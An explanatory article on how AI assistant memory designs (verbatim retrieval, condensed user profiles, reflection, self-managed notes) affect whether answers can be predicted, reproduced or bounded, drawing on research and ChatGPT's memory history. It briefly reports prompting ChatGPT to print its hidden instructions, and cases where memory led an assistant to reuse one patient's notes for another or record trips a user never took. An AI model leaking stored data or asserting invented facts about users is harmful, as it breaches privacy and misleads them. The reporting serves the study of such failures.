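# Memory architectures and the predictability of AI assistants

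## What is assistant memory, and what does it mean to predict, reproduce and bound behaviour?

Assistant memory is how an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, carries information from one conversation into later ones. For example, if a user mentions in March that their firm pays for client visits, the assistant can take that into account when it picks a hotel in June. The assistant combines a large language model, which is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, with ordinary software that includes the memory. Memory designs differ in what they store and how they retrieve it, and these differences affect whether anyone can predict the assistant's answer, reproduce an earlier one, or limit what the stored information can change.

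The model alone keeps nothing between calls. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary use does not change them. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as natively stateless, meaning that each run is independent of earlier runs. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers who build on Claude have to send the full conversation with every new message, and they may include earlier replies that Claude never wrote. The model has no record of its own to compare them with. A trial feature now lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation between messages as a thread, but the thread expires five minutes after its last request.

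A model's context window is the text available to it when it produces an answer. A memory feature keeps other text in a memory store outside the model and copies parts of it into the context window for later requests. The first version of ChatGPT's memory was a simple example. When Willison (2024) prompted ChatGPT to print its instructions, they described a tool named "bio" for saving notes, which "will appear in the model set context below in future conversations". Users could view the notes and delete any of them.

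### Memory, retraining and compaction

A company could also carry information forward by retraining, which changes the model's weights. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish nonparametric memory, held in text or databases outside the model, from parametric memory, held in the model's internal states or weights. They rate external stores strongest on tracing where a record came from and logging its deletion, and parametric memory weakest on audit and deletion, because a change inside the model is hard to localise. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) makes the same distinction in its formula for an agent's output, where memory acts only through the retrieved text and the weights stay constant. Two people using the same model with different memories are therefore talking to identical weights, and memory can change their answers only through text, which can be read,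 copied and removed.

Memory also differs from shortening a single long conversation. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the software can replace older turns with a summary, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* calls compaction. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) demonstrates both with a research agent that has to read eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Compaction lets the agent keep working after the documents have filled its window, but the next session would still start from scratch. To carry information into that session, the agent saves a note outside the window, for instance that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate, and reads it back when the session begins. Compaction and some forms of memory both use a model to condense text, so they can lose details in the same way.

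A very large context window is not memory either. Han and colleagues point out that it only lets a model take in more text at once, whereas a memory system requires decisions about what to store, when to update it, how to settle conflicts and what to delete. Those decisions seem to matter in practice. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, in which agents with active memory completed over 80% of tasks and agents that relied on a long context alone completed roughly 45%.

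### The write, read and use loop

Three formulas describe what a memory system does. M(t) is the memory store after t exchanges, x is the current request and the conversation around it, and y is the assistant's answer.

Write: M(t+1) = W(M(t), x, y)

Read: r = R(M(t), x)

Use: y ~ P(· | x, r)

In the write formula, the write procedure W produces the new store from the old store, the request and the answer. In the read formula, the read procedure R takes the store and the request and returns some text, r. In the use formula, the answer is drawn from all the answers the model might give to the request with r in view, and likelier answers are drawn more often. For each request, the read step runs first, then the use step, then the write step, sometimes hours later. Du writes the loop in much the same form, and the use formula follows *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues,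 2026). If r is empty, the use formula becomes P(· | x, ∅), the memory-free baseline, in which the same model answers the same request with no memory supplied.

M differs from r, a distinction that *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls crucial. A stored record has no effect if the read step never returns it. A user who looks through a list of saved memories sees M, but also needs to know something about R to infer much about the next answer.

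Chance and model judgement can enter at each step. A write procedure that appends every message to a file involves neither, but a model that writes the records has to judge what to keep and how to phrase it. Du gives the case of a user who corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, from which a system may derive the record that the user prefers day before month. That is a reasonable guess after three corrections and would be a weak one after only one, but the model determines how many are enough. Because a model's output is partly random, processing the same conversation twice can produce two different records. If the writing happens in the background, an answer may also depend on whether the process has already run.

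At the read step, a fixed rule such as "return the five closest matches" gives the same result for the same store and request, apart from small variations when the system uses approximate search to run faster. Some systems also have a model rewrite the user's question before searching, because the useful record may look nothing like the question. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and the useful record is a crash log from two sessions ago. The model's rewrite can vary from run to run, which changes the search results.

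The use step always involves a model. Apart from the random draw, the model has to judge whether a retrieved remark applies to the current case. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an office assistant in a medical practice that stores notes on one diabetic patient's treatment and months later uses them in a reply to another diabetic patient, even though every memory operation worked as intended. Their analysis measures separately how often the read step returns material unsuited to a request and how often the model then uses it. The first depends mainly on the memory design and the second mainly on the model.

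The write formula also includes the answer y, so an odd answer that would otherwise disappear when the conversation closes can become a record in memory. The read step may return that record next week, and it then shapes another answer. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps afterwards. The effects of a harmless accident of wording can also persist, which is partly why two assistants with the same design and nearly the same history can gradually come to behave differently.

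### A traveller and a hotel

An invented user makes the designs easier to compare. Over five sessions, a traveller tells a booking assistant the following.

| Session | Remark | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'm paying for Leeds myself, so book the cheapest hotel" | Trips the traveller pays for, perhaps only this one |
| 2 | "for client visits the firm pays, stay near their office" | Every client visit |
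| 3 | "no flights before 8 am" | Every flight, until the traveller withdraws it |
| 4 | "the 6.30 flight was fine this once" | One flight, now in the past |
| 5 | "I've moved from London to Bristol" | Replaces the old home city |

The test request, in a new conversation, is "Book a hotel for the client meeting in Leeds".

A good answer uses the remark from session 2 and looks for a hotel near the client's office, with no special effort to find the cheapest. It ignores the remark from session 1, because the traveller was paying then and is not paying now. The two remarks about flights are irrelevant to a hotel, and the 6.30 flight should not weaken the 8 am rule in any case. The move to Bristol would affect the journey to Leeds, but not where to stay there. The history does not include the meeting date or the client's address, so a good answer also asks for these or finds them in a calendar,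 instead of making them up. Without memory, the same model would also have to ask about budget and location, or guess.

The request shares the words "book", "hotel" and "Leeds" with the remark from session 1, but the only informative word it shares with the remark from session 2 is "client". A system that ranked remarks by shared words would therefore retrieve the wrong one, from session 1, first.

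### Four designs

The main designs differ in whether a fixed rule or a model performs each of the write and read steps. Du calls this perhaps the most consequential and least discussed dimension of agent memory, and describes fixed rules as "Predictable, easy to debug, but blind to context."

Verbatim retrieval uses a fixed rule for both steps. The software stores past text unchanged, so it keeps all five of the traveller's remarks as typed. When a request arrives, a matching procedure scores the stored passages against it and places the few with the highest scores in the context window.

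In the write step for a user profile, a model condenses past conversations into a summary of the user. The read step is usually trivial, because the software supplies the whole summary to each new conversation. The traveller's first two remarks might become one line about hotels, with or without their conditions.

Reflection adds a model that draws general conclusions from stored records, such as "this traveller watches costs", and saves each conclusion as a new record. A fixed rule then typically searches the original records and the conclusions together. Because the model writes some of the records, the read step can return a sentence that the user never said.

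In self-managed memory, the model performs both steps. *MemGPT* (2023) gave a model functions for reading and writing outside storage and for editing its own context, a design modelled on how an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk. Anthropic's memory tool for developers lets Claude create, read, update and delete files. The hotel remark from session 2 reaches the answer only if the model saved it and later looks it up.

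Real products mix these. From April 2025, ChatGPT used both notes saved during a chat and a background process that drew on many past chats, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has two memory systems as well as compaction, according to He. A statement about "ChatGPT's memory" may therefore be true of one component but not another.

### Predict, reproduce, bound

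To predict an assistant's behaviour is to forecast its answer from the design, the user's history and the request. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers a way to measure how far this is possible. Slightly simplified, its formula for unpredictability is

Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | H), v ) ]

Here V is some measurable feature of the outcome, H is the history so far, F is the set of feasible forecasting methods, and S is a penalty for the gap between the forecast p̂ and the actual value v. Q is the average penalty for the best method in F. V can be the full text of the answer or a single fact about it. For the traveller, it could be whether the hotel is within a mile of the client's office.

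Under this formula, predictability depends on the forecaster. A developer who can open the memory store may predict well where a user who half remembers five conversations cannot. A system with no randomness has a Q of zero for a forecaster with no limits, but finding that forecaster may be intractable in practice. Randomness limits how well any forecaster can do. If an outcome occurs 70% of the time, even a perfect forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.21 on the Brier score, a standard measure that squares the error. For a memoryless system, H drops out of the formula, and the forecaster needs to know only the request, the system and the user. If the system has memory, the forecaster must also know the history.

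In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Their "consistency" is closer to reproduction. They run a task several times under identical conditions and score its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Over ten runs, ten successes or ten failures score 1, eight successes score 0.36, and five score 0.

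Reproducing an answer here means using records to re-create an earlier memory state and the answer given from it. The consistency score requires identical conditions, but an assistant's memory has usually changed since it gave the answer. Reproduction therefore requires a snapshot, which is a frozen copy of the memory store at that moment, and a record of which model answered and with what settings. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) accordingly lists recoverability and governability as further things to evaluate in systems that retain memory.

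To bound behaviour is to state in advance what memory can and cannot change, with grounds to trust the limit. A year without a bad booking is not sufficient grounds, because one could still happen. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety similarly. They compute it as one minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity, and they keep it out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1% would still average well. The formulas above give one simple bound. If the read step returns nothing for medical questions, for example, then answers to them come from the memory-free baseline, whatever the store contains. However, memory can still affect these answers indirectly if it influenced an earlier answer in the same conversation, because that earlier answer is part of x.

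A system can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose the booking assistant keeps a profile and overwrites it every night. For a year it has put the traveller up near the client's office on every client visit, so anyone who knows the pattern can predict the Leeds booking with fair confidence. But nobody can reproduce last spring's booking, because the profile used to make it has been overwritten, and nothing stops the profile from also affecting restaurant advice or the tone of an email.

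The behaviour of an assistant that logs everything can be reproducible without being predictable or bounded. An engineer with the snapshot, the retrieved text, the model version and the settings that fix the random draw can replay the Leeds booking and get the same hotel. But nobody could tell beforehand whether the remark from session 1 or the one from session 2 would get the higher matching score, and no rule excluded either.

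If a model manages its own notes, keeps no old versions of them, and picks hotels in ways nobody expects, the firm can neither predict its bookings nor reproduce them. The firm can still bound them by passing each booking through a few lines of ordinary code that reject any hotel not on its approved list. Because this code doesn't use the memory, nothing stored there can lead to a booking at an unapproved hotel.

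A more capable model does not automatically have these properties. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had produced only small improvements in reliability.

A user's requests change over time along with the memory store, which makes it harder to measure what memory contributes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, covering January 2000 to August 2001, as the company neared collapse. The running count of unsafe replies rose both with and without memory, because the emails were growing more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, they hold the requests fixed. They freeze snapshots of the store after increasing numbers of exchanges and run the same probes (fixed test requests) on each snapshot, without saving the results. They then repeat every probe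 without memory. They count a failure as memory-induced only if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without memory is safe, and the unsafe content traces back to the retrieved text.

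## How does stored text, retrieved word for word, steer an answer?

Verbatim retrieval uses fixed rules to store past text and find the passages that best match a request. The way the software splits the text and converts it into numbers affects which passages match best.

### From conversation to retrieved passages

The software first cuts each conversation into passages, either after a fixed number of words or after each conversational turn, as in *Causal Memory Policy* (2026). It later scores and returns each passage as a unit, so if a cut falls in the middle of the traveller's first remark, "so book the cheapest hotel" can come back without "I'm paying for Leeds myself". If a passage is very long, the software may score only its opening. In the agent memories analysed in *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), 96.6% of the scores were based on a truncated opening, although the useful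 content was mostly near the end.

Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers also called an embedding. The model is a neural network trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. "Stay near their office" can therefore match a request for a hotel, even though the two share no words. The model in *Causal Memory Policy* produces 384 numbers per passage.

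When a request arrives, the same model turns it into a vector q. The software compares q with each stored vector m by cosine similarity:

sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. This sum is divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, so that only direction affects the score. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

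Finally, the software returns the k passages with the highest scores, often after discarding any below a cutoff. *CALMem* (2026), a memory system for chat assistants, compares the request with every stored passage, drops those scoring below 0.4 and returns the top five. *Causal Memory Policy* uses a cutoff of 0.3. Users rarely see these settings, but changing any of them can change what the model reads.

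### How a new entry displaces an old one

Suppose k is 3 and four stored passages score 0.81, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76 against a request. The model receives the first three. The user then has a conversation about something else, and one passage from it scores 0.775 against the same request. The new passage takes third place and the one at 0.77 drops out, although nobody edited or deleted it and it is as relevant as before. If the dropped passage held a condition that mattered, the same request can now get a different answer.

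A new passage changes the results for a request only if it scores above the current k-th highest score, which was 0.77 here. In a store that only grows, that score can rise but never fall, so a displaced passage stays out of the results for that request unless someone deletes other entries.

Rewording the request can have the same effect. *UMEM* (2026) proves that, for vectors of length 1, the scores two requests q₁ and q₂ give the same passage differ by at most √(2 − 2 q₁ · q₂), and concludes that similar requests retrieve largely the same passages. That is plausible for most of the list, but the limit is loose. For two requests with a similarity of 0.99, it is 0.14, 14 times the gap between the third and fourth passages in the example.

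Passages ranked below the top result can greatly affect an answer. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, filled a store with public facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for, and asked for the current value. Two retrieval methods ranked the same statement first for all 468 questions, and it was nearly always the right one. They differed only in ranks two to five, where one method included older versions of the fact. Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, answered 98.3% of the questions correctly without the older versions and 32.7% with them. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 97.9% and 68.4%. This was a severe test because the lower passages contradicted the top one. An unrelated passage would usually do less harm, unless it displaced something the answer needed.

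### Keeping everything, or only the latest

Two simpler variants need no similarity scores. One copies the whole history into the context window, so no text is dropped until the history outgrows the window. The other copies only the last few exchanges. Users can then tell which text the model will receive by counting exchanges, and an old remark loses its direct effect after a known number of new exchanges. This narrow scope probably explains why, in the tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, memory-induced violations stayed roughly flat with recent-only memory but rose steeply with broad similarity search.

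An assistant that sees only recent exchanges loses what came earlier. *MemBench* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the three variants using Qwen2.5-7B, on multiple-choice questions about preferences that users had only implied, such as a taste for sweet food that showed in several dishes. When conversations grew from about 10,000 tokens to about 100,000, much of it unrelated padding, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 53.3% with the full history and from 70.0% to 33.3% with recent exchanges, but rose from 69.2% to 83.3% with retrieval. The longer test had only 30 questions. Current models also handle far more text, so the full history would probably do better today. A stronger model would not help recent-only memory in the same way, because the missing text is not in the context window.

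### What comes back for the Leeds request

The traveller's test request is "Book a hotel for the client meeting in Leeds". Given the full history, the model has to sort through all five remarks. Given only the last three, two about flights and one about the move to Bristol, it has to ask about budget and location, as it would without memory.

Similarity search with k = 3 would probably rank the remark from session 1 first, because it concerns the same action in the same city, and the remark from session 2, about staying near the office on client visits, second. One of the other three would come third only because the search returns three results, unless it fell below the cutoff. The exact order depends on the embedding model.

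Retrieval therefore probably gives the model both the right remark and the wrong one. Exact wording helps because the instruction to book the cheapest hotel comes back with its condition, "I'm paying for Leeds myself", and a model that checks the condition can detect that it no longer holds.

A year later, the search is harder because the store may hold dozens of messages like "book a hotel in Leeds for my sister's wedding" or "the Leeds hotel was noisy". Each could outscore the remark about client visits, which doesn't name a city or include the word "hotel". The firm's rule would still apply, but the model would no longer receive it.

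### What a developer can inspect

Because the write step is a fixed rule, every record is text that the user or the assistant wrote. The software can log the exact passages retrieved for each answer, with their scores and order. If the Leeds booking goes wrong, an engineer can check whether the remark from session 2 reached the model. If it did not, the read step failed; otherwise, the problem is in the use step. The engineer can also remove one passage and run the request again, or test a planned request on the current store to see which passages it would retrieve.

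A developer with access to the store can therefore predict the read step almost perfectly, but a user cannot, because nobody can tell by eye whether a remark will score 0.775 or 0.765.

Software can also check the passages before the model answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that looks at the request and the retrieved text. Averaged across eight memory designs, it caught 97.0% of memory-induced violations in one simulated office and 98.4% in another, but it also raised many false alarms.

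### Passages that no longer hold

A similarity score does not depend on whether a passage is still true. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) gives the example of a store that contains both "the service runs on port 8000" and, after a migration, "the service runs on port 8080". Both match a question about the port almost equally well. Yadav, who develops a competing memory product, measured the similarity of 98 pairs of statements. The 22 contradictions averaged 0.812 and the 32 restatements 0.800, because changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. The samples are too small for the difference between the averages to mean much, but the scores overlap so much that no cutoff could separate the two groups. When a small model answered questions about changed facts using plain retrieval, it gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time.

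In Murshed's larger test, plain similarity search ranked an outdated statement first for 53.0% of the questions and the current one for 46.4%. Sorting the top two matches by date put the current statement first 92.5% of the time, but it lowered Qwen's accuracy from 55.8% to 32.9% while raising GLM's from 61.1% to 67.7%. When Murshed showed Qwen the same passages in reverse order, date sorting raised its accuracy 13.9 points above plain retrieval. With the year printed next to each statement, both models answered about 96% of the questions correctly from plain retrieval. Much of the failure therefore came from how the software presented the passages, and was easy to fix.

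Murshed's questions all concern facts that changed, so they overstate how often a typical user would encounter the problem. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) adjusts for this. Its tests of personal memory deliberately revised 80% of the facts. In those tests, a store that did not label which fact each record was about put an outdated value in 70.3% of prompts, usually beside the current one. When the results are reweighted to represent a store where 70% of facts never change, retrieval is clean 60.3% of the time without labels and 87.7% with them.

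Dates do not show whether a remark applied only once. If the traveller asks for a flight to Edinburgh, both "no flights before 8 am" and "the 6.30 flight was fine this once" match the request well. The exception is newer, so a rule that prefers the latest record would handle the move to Bristol correctly but would treat the exception as the traveller's current preference. To avoid that error, the model has to take the words "this once" into account.

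Similarity may also be a poor guide to whether a passage helps at all. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* compares similarity with measured usefulness for 1,157 memory-task pairs and finds a rank correlation of only 0.087, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Truncation probably explains part of this low correlation. The memory made no difference in 84.8% of the pairs, which also lowers the correlation, so the result does not show that similarity fails in general.

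### Copying past answers

Stored conversations usually include the assistant's own answers, and a model can treat these as examples to copy. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the new output tends to resemble the stored output, which Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call experience-following in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They tested three agents, mainly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records (2,392 tasks), one planned a car's path (2,000 tasks) and one identified attacks in network traffic (1,200 tasks). For each task, the software retrieved one to four similar past tasks and showed the model their outputs.

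Each agent started with 100 or 180 records, and the researchers varied which new ones the software saved.

| What the software saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task and output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that an automatic check approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

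Saving everything, which is the plainest form of verbatim storage, did worse than saving nothing new, though the difference for network attacks was negligible.

Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so similar outputs alone do not prove copying. Two further experiments with the driving agent provide stronger evidence. In one, the researchers retrieved the same past tasks but replaced the stored outputs with correct paths, which improved performance at once. When the agent saved everything, the gap between the normal and corrected runs widened over time, as errors entered the store and influenced later outputs. In the other, they added random errors to the starting records, and performance dropped within 500 tasks even though the store did not change after that.

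Experience-following makes an answer easier to predict for someone who can see the retrieved record, even if the record is wrong. Suppose the booking assistant once chose a hotel near the traveller's office instead of the client's. If that conversation stays in the store, the assistant may repeat the mistake the next time it books a client visit and add a second copy of it to the store.

Some records repeatedly led to bad results even though they closely resembled the new task. Xiong and colleagues deleted records whose results were poor on average over at least five uses. Deleting them raised the health-records agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7% when results were judged against the correct answers. When a model judged the results instead, the network agent's score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, so this kind of deletion needs a reliable judge.

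Raw records did better in more recent tests. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested three newer open models on household, shopping and science tasks. Agents that retrieved raw records of their past attempts beat a standard agent without them in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. For example, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 27.2% on the science tasks without the records and 43.8% with them. The records included whether each attempt had succeeded, which may have helped the models avoid copying failures. However, the researchers warn that mistakes in raw records can influence later attempts.

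### A test with reversed facts

A record can also be correct when it is saved and become wrong later. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated this with streams of 160 tasks in four phases of 40. For each task, the agent chooses a tool, and a hidden setting determines which tool works. The agent learns only whether its choice succeeded. The setting is stable in the first phase, drifts slightly in the second, reverses in the third and returns in the fourth. Scripts made the choices in place of a language model, so differences in the results come from the memory designs. The researchers ran 50 random streams, then repeated the test with real data files and software tools.

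| Memory design | Success during the reversal, simulated | Success during the reversal, real files |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only (every record stays retrievable) | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Last-write-wins (a new record replaces the old one) | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| No memory | 30.9% | 29.8% |
| TEPA (withdraws contradicted records) | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory because it kept returning the tool that used to work. Last-write-wins memory can replace an old record, but here it saved only successful choices. After the reversal, the old tool kept failing, but its record stayed in place until another tool succeeded.

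Last-write-wins does much better when someone states the new fact. On a separate benchmark of stated changes, it scored 89.0%, the same as TEPA, while append-only memory scored 58.3%. The traveller's move to Bristol is a stated change. If the firm stopped paying for hotels near clients' offices without announcing it, the assistant might see only rejected bookings, which is closer to the reversal test.

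TEPA counts the evidence for and against each record. Once the contradictions are strong enough, it stops retrieving the record but keeps it in an archive. Most of its failures during the reversal came in the first few tasks, before enough contradictions had accumulated. Its lead over append-only memory was 74.0 points in that phase but only 16.7 points over the whole stream, which implies that append-only memory did slightly better on average in the other three phases. TEPA also relies on labels that identify which records concern the same thing. When the researchers corrupted 20% of these labels, its success during the reversal fell to 77.7%.

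Zhou and colleagues also give a formula for the harm. If the read step returns an outdated value with probability ξ, and the agent then follows it with probability η, the store causes errors at a rate at least ξη higher than a store that withdraws the value and keeps the current one. For example, if an outdated hotel rule is retrieved for half of all requests and the model follows it in 40% of those cases, that adds at least 20 errors per 100 requests. Memory becomes worse than no memory when this harm exceeds the benefit from records that are still correct. η also depends on how the software presents the passages. A language model might abandon a failing tool sooner than these scripts did, so the 21.0% is not a forecast for real assistants.

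In another simulation, an old profile conflicted with newer feedback from the current session. During the reversal, the agent succeeded 13.8% of the time with append-only memory, compared with 83.7% with no memory and 87.2% with a version of TEPA that tests records before using them. Over the whole stream, that version differed from no memory by only 0.2 points, probably because the current session already contained what the agent needed.

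## What happens when past chats are condensed into a user profile?

With a user profile, the assistant works from a model's summary of past conversations instead of the user's own words.

### How a model writes and updates a profile

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, a test of memory systems, divide the write step into extraction and updating. In simplified notation:

S = E(D)

M(t+1) = U(M(t), S)

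In the first line, a model reads the new conversations D and extracts the statements S that seem worth keeping. In the second, it merges those statements with the old profile M(t), settles any conflicts and writes the new profile.

Extraction is harder than copying because people rarely talk in self-contained facts. The traveller's remark "the 6.30 flight was fine this once" means little without the conversation about that flight. In *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that most systems extract everything in a single pass, so they save small talk, guess what pronouns refer to and store information the user has not finished giving. Their model can instead save a message, hold it until later messages complete it, search older records to work out what it refers to, or ignore it. In training, they penalise it most heavily for saving a message when it should not, because that leaves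 a bad record in the store.

Updating also takes judgement, for instance to tell a lasting change like the move to Bristol from a single early flight. The profile has to stay short as well, because its text takes up space in every conversation, and conditions and exceptions are easy to cut. A model could plausibly write either of these profiles from the traveller's five remarks:

| Subject | Profile A | Profile B |
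|---|---|---|
| Hotels | "Wants the cheapest hotel when paying for himself. On client visits the firm pays, and he stays near the client's office." | "Prefers the cheapest hotels. Visits clients for work." |
| Flights | "No flights before 8 am. Accepted a 6.30 flight once." | "Prefers flights after 8 am but is flexible." |
| Home | "Lives in Bristol, previously London." | "Lives in Bristol." |

When the traveller asks for a hotel for the client meeting in Leeds, an assistant with profile A should look near the client's office and ask for the address and date. With profile B, it would probably choose the cheapest hotel in Leeds, which might be across the city from the meeting.

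Every line of profile B comes from something the traveller said, so a check for invented statements might find nothing wrong. The model that makes the booking can't detect the problem either, because the profile omits the words "I'm paying for Leeds myself".

### Why a profile reaches every request

The software adds the whole profile to every conversation, so R(M, x) = M for every request x. Until the next update, anyone who can read the profile knows what text the software will add to the context window. Rewording the request doesn't change that text, although it can in verbatim retrieval.

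The drawback is that the model never answers a request without the profile. Even a question about spelling comes with the traveller's hotel preferences, and the model has to recognise that they don't matter. *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) describes a case where this went wrong. Willison uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The image included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the place in California where he lives. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it matched the setting of the photo and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. A model's explanation of its own output can be wrong, but the place was in his profile and not in his request.

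A profile can also be out of date. *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System* (Khemani, 2026) reports on a year of reverse engineering assistants. Khemani's ChatGPT profile had 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens and changed every few days, while Claude's had roughly 1,000 tokens and changed every 24 hours. Companies pay both to update a profile and to process it in each conversation, so a longer profile leaves less money for frequent updates. If the traveller mentions one morning that the firm has stopped paying for hotels near clients, a new conversation that afternoon may still follow the old rule. A few days later, the same request could get a different answer although the traveller has done nothing in between.

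Some assistants fetch old conversations only when they seem relevant. According to Khemani, Claude worked this way when it gained memory in August 2025. It started each conversation with no personal information and searched past chats by keyword or date when it judged this necessary. Anthropic began adding a profile the following month, and OpenAI later gave ChatGPT a tool for searching past chats, so both products now combine the two designs. The profile is the steady part, while the fetched text depends on the model's judgement about each request. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response.

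### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI announced a small test of ChatGPT's memory in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (February 2024). It dates the launch of the feature, a list of notes now called saved memories, to April 2024. OpenAI wrote in its 2026 post on dreaming that the system had relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July".

ChatGPT usually chose what to save to its visible list of memories without a direct request from the user. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 saved memories from data donated by 80 users. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. The researchers identified requests by trigger words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some, but probably too few to change this conclusion.

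In April 2025, OpenAI added the first version of a background process it calls dreaming. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* describes the text that this process added to the context window, based on prompting ChatGPT on two accounts to print its instructions. One part listed the user's presumed preferences about responses, and others covered past topics and facts about the user. The text also included the user's messages from about 40 recent conversations, without ChatGPT's replies, and details such as device type and average message length.

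Many entries had a confidence label, but it was always "high", so it can't help the model distinguish a stated fact from a guess. Text obtained this way may contain errors, since ChatGPT sometimes printed saved memories that did not exist. However, Willison found sections with the same headings in his own profile.

OpenAI released a rebuilt version of dreaming in June 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. The profile updates without the user asking.

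OpenAI's main argument for updating notes automatically is that they go out of date and users don't maintain them. In its example, a user tells ChatGPT they are in Singapore and need dinner that night. After returning to California, they ask for a takeaway place that is still open, and ChatGPT suggests restaurants in Singapore. The new system is supposed to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip ends, and then recommend places near home. Notes can also conflict. The technology site Thurrott quotes an OpenAI FAQ that gives the example of "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

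Saved memories can go out of date. Khemani's still included a planned trip to Bengaluru when he was in San Francisco. But updating memories automatically can introduce new errors. Khemani had discussed Thailand and Turkey with ChatGPT as alternatives for a holiday, and his profile later recorded that he had travelled to both, in overlapping periods of 2025. He had never been to Turkey. He and his partner had settled on Thailand in person, so ChatGPT had no record of the decision. The Singapore revision carries a similar risk, because the date alone doesn't show whether the trip went ahead. When two trips overlap, a system could ask the user about them, but Khemani's profile recorded both as facts.

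### What a 71.3% score means

OpenAI tested the three versions on recalling facts, following preferences and staying current. The recall test uses prompts that require a fact about the user, such as which camera they own. The preference test checks, for example, whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. In the test of staying current, the right answer depends on how much time has passed.

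Factual recall rose from 41.5% with saved memories alone to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026, according to The Decoder. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that the score for following preferences rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 55.3% in 2025 and 71.3% in 2026. The score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

These are large gains, but at 71.3% ChatGPT still failed to follow the preference in more than a quarter of cases. If each booking carried that risk independently, the chance of five in a row following a stored preference would be about 18%. In practice, failures are probably more common for some preferences than for others. ChatGPT may nearly always remember that someone is vegetarian but often overlook a rule that needs more interpretation, such as the traveller's rule about client visits, and he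 can't tell from an average which of his preferences it is likely to miss.

The scores also combine all three steps of memory. When an answer ignores a preference, the profile may have omitted it, or the model may have failed to apply it. Better summaries would fix only the first problem. None of the three aims covers setting a preference aside when it doesn't fit the request, so a system could score well on all of them and still add unwanted signs to pictures of dogs.

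OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises people to use saved memories for anything they want ChatGPT to always keep in mind, because details from past chats can change. A saved note keeps its wording, but the model can still fail to follow it. If a mistake would be serious, as with a food allergy, repeating the note in the request is safer.

### What the user can see

Willison objects to the 2025 profile because it took away his control over the context. He sees prompting largely as choosing what text the model receives. He could read the older notes and delete any that interfered, but the profile added text that he had not chosen and could view only by getting ChatGPT to print it. It also spoiled an experiment in which he asked ChatGPT to guess where a photo was taken. He realised that his past chats had already revealed his location, and he had to start again.

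Reading the profile reassured him a little. He had worried that a silly request, such as asking ChatGPT to pretend to be a Russian walrus, might have an outsized effect on later chats, and he thought the model had made good choices about what to emphasise. His objection remains, though, because even a well-written profile enters conversations where he doesn't want it. According to Embrace The Red, one user may also be unable to reproduce another's result because their histories differ.

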